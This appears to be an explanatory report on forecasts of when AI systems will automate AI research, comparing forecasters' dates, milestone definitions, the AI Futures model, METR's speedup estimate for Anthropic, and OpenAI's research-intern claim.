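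- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, but progress can go no faster than the tasks it can't do.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over a task, people discover that further progress needs something new from them.

All four views can explain why human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic after Claude began writing most of the code. On the explosion view, review is the next job to automate, and Claude already does part of it. On the expanding-pie view, reviewing so much AI-written code is a new kind of work, and automating it will create another new kind. Someone who favors the Amdahl's law view would say that writing code was unusually easy to automate because computers can test it, so the remaining work is of a different kind. On the fizzle view, AI may automate review too, but the extra research will bring smaller and smaller gains.

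The number of missing steps also depends on how people group them. "Research taste" is one row of the table but includes choosing a goal, picking the next experiment, noticing strange results and knowing when to give up. A single advance might be enough if one training method improves all of these together, but several steps remain if each needs its own data and measure of success.

Both sides can also explain away evidence against them. In 2025, for example, sceptics could note that leading models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, which is easy for a person. Optimists could reply that the models only needed better software tools. When AI later masters such a task, a sceptic can say it was never one of the hard ones. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

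The expanding-pie view will look more plausible if researchers at AI companies keep finding new kinds of work as AI takes over their old tasks, while the explosion view will look more plausible if their role shrinks and nothing replaces it. How companies allocate computing power could also be evidence, since managers who trust an AI system's research taste should give more computing power to the experiments it designs.

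Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through four levels of research work, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. Most tests cover the first two levels, and when the workshop report came out in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the other two. Anthropic's later test of Claude's suggested next steps covers part of the third. Some agents already run whole research projects, from proposing an idea to writing the paper. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that such agents can make training cheaper or faster without making the research process itself more efficient. Systems that improve themselves have shown promise in programming, but it is unclear how well they can make research on leading models more efficient. Toner and colleagues warn that clear evidence of progress on the top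 two levels may not appear until shortly before AI can do the whole job.

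## When do forecasters expect AI research to run without people, and why do their dates differ?

Most forecasters who gave a date during 2026 expect AI systems to take over AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s. In November, several moved their dates earlier in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The dates are hard to compare because some are for AI that needs no people and others are for AI that people would still supervise.

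Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark thinks AI can already do most or all of the engineering involved. A month earlier, Ryan Greenblatt had estimated roughly half that chance in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE).

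In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast for the AI Futures Project, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dropped his earlier view that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters have read too much into METR's findings.

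The table also includes the median from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. A reader quoted that median in a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of its research thresholds.

| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
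| The essay *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* | 2026 | Recursive self-improvement in 2028 | Under 10% |
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | April 2026 | Removing people would slow AI research by only about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | April 2026 | AI alone would do more AI research than people with 2020's AI | 30% by the end of 2028; median early 2031 |
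| Cotra, as reported by Redwood Research | April 2026 | Nearly the same | Median early 2030 |
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | September 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median February 2033 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
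| FutureSearch | October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports reaching a research threshold | About 31% before the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
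| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027; a surprise if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 |

### What "without people" means

Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The definitions differ mainly in how fast AI systems would have to work alone.

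| Milestone | Pace that AI systems must reach alone |
|---|---|
| Adequacy (Cotra): AI makes some progress with no people | Anything above 0 |
| Parity (Cotra and Greenblatt): AI alone beats people with 2020's AI | Above 1 |
| Full automation (Cotra): losing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | Above 3 |
| Full automation (Greenblatt): losing people slows progress by about 5% | About 3.8 |

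This company could reach parity and still lose three-quarters of its pace if all its people left. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman researcher" milestone is similar to parity, in that the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A 2027 forecast for this milestone therefore doesn't mean people will have nothing left to contribute by then. Clark's milestone sets no minimum pace, so a company might reach it earlier.

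Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will progress after it takes over research. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, placed his median dates for the superhuman researcher and for AI that beats top experts at everything only a month apart, in late 2028. Greenblatt expects about 1.75 years between parity and that more general AI. Tadepalli notes that people with later dates often expect progress to stall between these milestones, for instance because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's report on Anthropic is no evidence against that view, because it covers only AI research.

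### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research in three stages.

1. **Automate coding.** AI does a growing share of the programming until the company reaches the "automated coder" milestone, at which it would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones.
2. **Automate research taste.** Faster coding helps only if researchers choose good experiments, so the model also estimates how quickly AI's judgment improves. Eli Lifland assumes that the best human researcher's taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's. Kokotajlo expects AI's taste to improve about 30% faster than Lifland does.
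3. **Feed the gains back.** Better methods produce more capable AI, which codes and chooses experiments better. As in the growth equation, progress accelerates only if these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new methods.

Since August, the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI system before better methods produce gains. This change makes very fast acceleration less likely.

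The forecasters predict when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating a measure of AI's coding ability. They first used METR's time horizon, but disagreed about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo estimated three years of human work and Lifland estimated about 125 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, or about 30 months at the 5.5 months per doubling that both then assumed.

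The model lets later doublings come faster, which shortens that difference. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must keep getting shorter. A reader with a physics background objected that a horizon of about ten years would already cover all the programming in one person's career. If so, AI could surpass human programmers without the trend speeding up.

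In August the AI Futures Project added coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version of the calculation, the gain (uplift minus 1) keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

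The next table shows how much the date depends on the first two estimates. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's trial, which METR considers too low, and 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported. A doubling time of 3.6 months is closer to the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder if the gain doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 5 months |
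|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

The project's third measure is the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence, because he guessed the main inputs for all three, and the forecasters accept that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

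Readers of the AI Futures Project's update also objected to the new measures. Uplift measures how much AI helps programmers, not whether it can replace them. Revenue can rise because more companies buy AI, even if the AI hasn't improved. Extrapolating revenue can also give absurd results. In July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its pace over the previous five and a half months, it would match the current output of the whole world economy in early 2028.

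### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The new model's first results, in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The forecasters have moved their dates earlier in every update since.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated |
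| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | The project added uplift and revenue as measures |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April both forecasters shortened the doubling time they assumed for METR's time horizon, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

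The November revision was larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and his co-authors expected it later.

### Why Clark's estimate is twice Greenblatt's

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of full automation by mid-2028 and a 50% chance by early 2031. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it grows by nearly 10 percentage points a year and reaches about 30% at the end of 2028. Greenblatt's own post gives similar figures for that date, 30% for parity and about 26% for full automation. Clark's estimate for the same date is about 60%.

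Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Clark's milestone allows AI to work more slowly alone than Greenblatt's full automation does. But Greenblatt's probability of full automation doesn't reach 50% until early 2031, so definitions could explain the whole gap only if Clark's milestone came more than two years before full automation.

The two also disagree about what holds AI back. Clark shares Anthropic's view that most progress comes from scaling up what works and fixing what breaks. Even a fairly uncreative AI could do that, though it would progress more slowly than one with original ideas. Clark gives 2027 only a 30% chance because AI research sometimes needs unorthodox ideas, and as of May AI had not produced any that transformed a field.

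Greenblatt thinks AI is far better at work that is easy and cheap to check than at other work. On software tasks of this kind, an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins a project. In March, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon for these tasks was between a month and several years, roughly 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. For typical work inside AI companies, Greenblatt thinks the time horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

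Much of the research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgment. When Greenblatt gave agents an AI research problem that people had already worked on extensively, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. Poor ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue held the agents back. Greenblatt thought that, at the rate AI was then improving, it was at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgment.

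Newer evidence on this point favors Clark. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, although only on tasks with checkable answers. AI's later results in mathematics also helped persuade Patel. But testing an idea for a new model may take an expensive training run, while a proof can be checked step by step.

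Wiblin gives another reason why people may be hard to remove from AI research. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model completes a set of tasks half the time, it always succeeds at a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help with the middle third, but a person still has to do the last third. Wiblin adds that the people METR timed were new to the code, and that someone who knew it well might in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time.

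### What does METR's speedup imply?

Most of the November revisions depend on how forecasters interpret METR's report. Lifland and colleagues conclude from the doubled pace, and from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase, that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

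The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate and also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more to research speed | July or December 2027 |
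| The share of Anthropic's research that AI does keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report keep growing on trend | Mid-2028 |

These dates rely heavily on data about one company, so they are less independent than they look. The first date is also the least secure. It moved later when the forecasters also required their simulations to match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May.

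METR would not be surprised if the true increase in Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If it were 1.3-fold and AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but a company can expand its computing power for experiments separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were using coding agents more, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so it is hard to separate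 the two causes.

If extra processors explain much of the speedup, AI is speeding up research by a factor of less than 1.7, and the superhuman researcher is probably further away. Progress could still stay fast as long as companies keep adding processors.

### Did OpenAI meet its target?

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The company defined the intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

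By that definition, OpenAI has a reasonable case. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. The typical researcher used agents daily, with usage worth more than $600 a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Several teams that held in-person sessions to help researchers troubleshoot experiments reported fewer visitors, and one ended its sessions.

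But the agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than a few days. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI also chose the definition and took the measurements itself.

OpenAI describes its 2028 target as an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so meeting it would not remove people from research either. OpenAI could meet the target on time even if Clark's forecast for the end of that year turned out wrong.

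### Interests

AI companies have a commercial incentive to forecast early dates, which can attract investors and staff. Clark reports that the startup Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Clark describes the 60% forecast as reluctant and bases it mainly on public test results that others can check.

The AI Futures Project has a policy interest in early dates. Its forecasters want companies to pause or greatly slow the development of leading models, and an early date makes that case more urgent. They also became known for a scenario set in 2027. Still, they published a much later forecast in December 2025, when their new model gave later dates.

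Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt criticized this date and expected events to clearly disprove it by mid-2027. Anthropic did not make clear whether it considered the outcome more likely than not, which would make a missed prediction harder to judge.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Kokotajlo's best-known early forecast, written in 2021, described the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo on the next scenario.

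That scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they also gave some probability to much longer delays. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had correctly predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026, but it had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-year. In November the forecasters found that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison used only one measure, whereas the August grade combined several, so it doesn't show that progress as a whole had overtaken the scenario.

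Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but they did not. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described progress that year as faster than before "but not much faster". Over the following months, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy predicted in October 2025 that agents would take another decade to work properly, but reversed that view two months later.

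These errors suggest that many forecasters react strongly to the latest models. The AI Futures Project moved to later dates in December 2025, then to earlier ones three months afterward. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people should have made a large part of the November revisions months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their own pace.

People who predict benchmark scores well may not be as good at predicting when full automation will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, and differs from Lifland mainly in thinking that benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress toward it. High scores therefore do little to refute Erdil's position.

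Some shorter-term forecasts are also becoming harder to check. Clark reports that Cotra thought models might reach a time horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. However, METR's tasks could not measure much beyond 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

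Deliberate slowdowns will make the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 harder to judge. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. If companies pause for much longer than the delay Anthropic has announced, and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.
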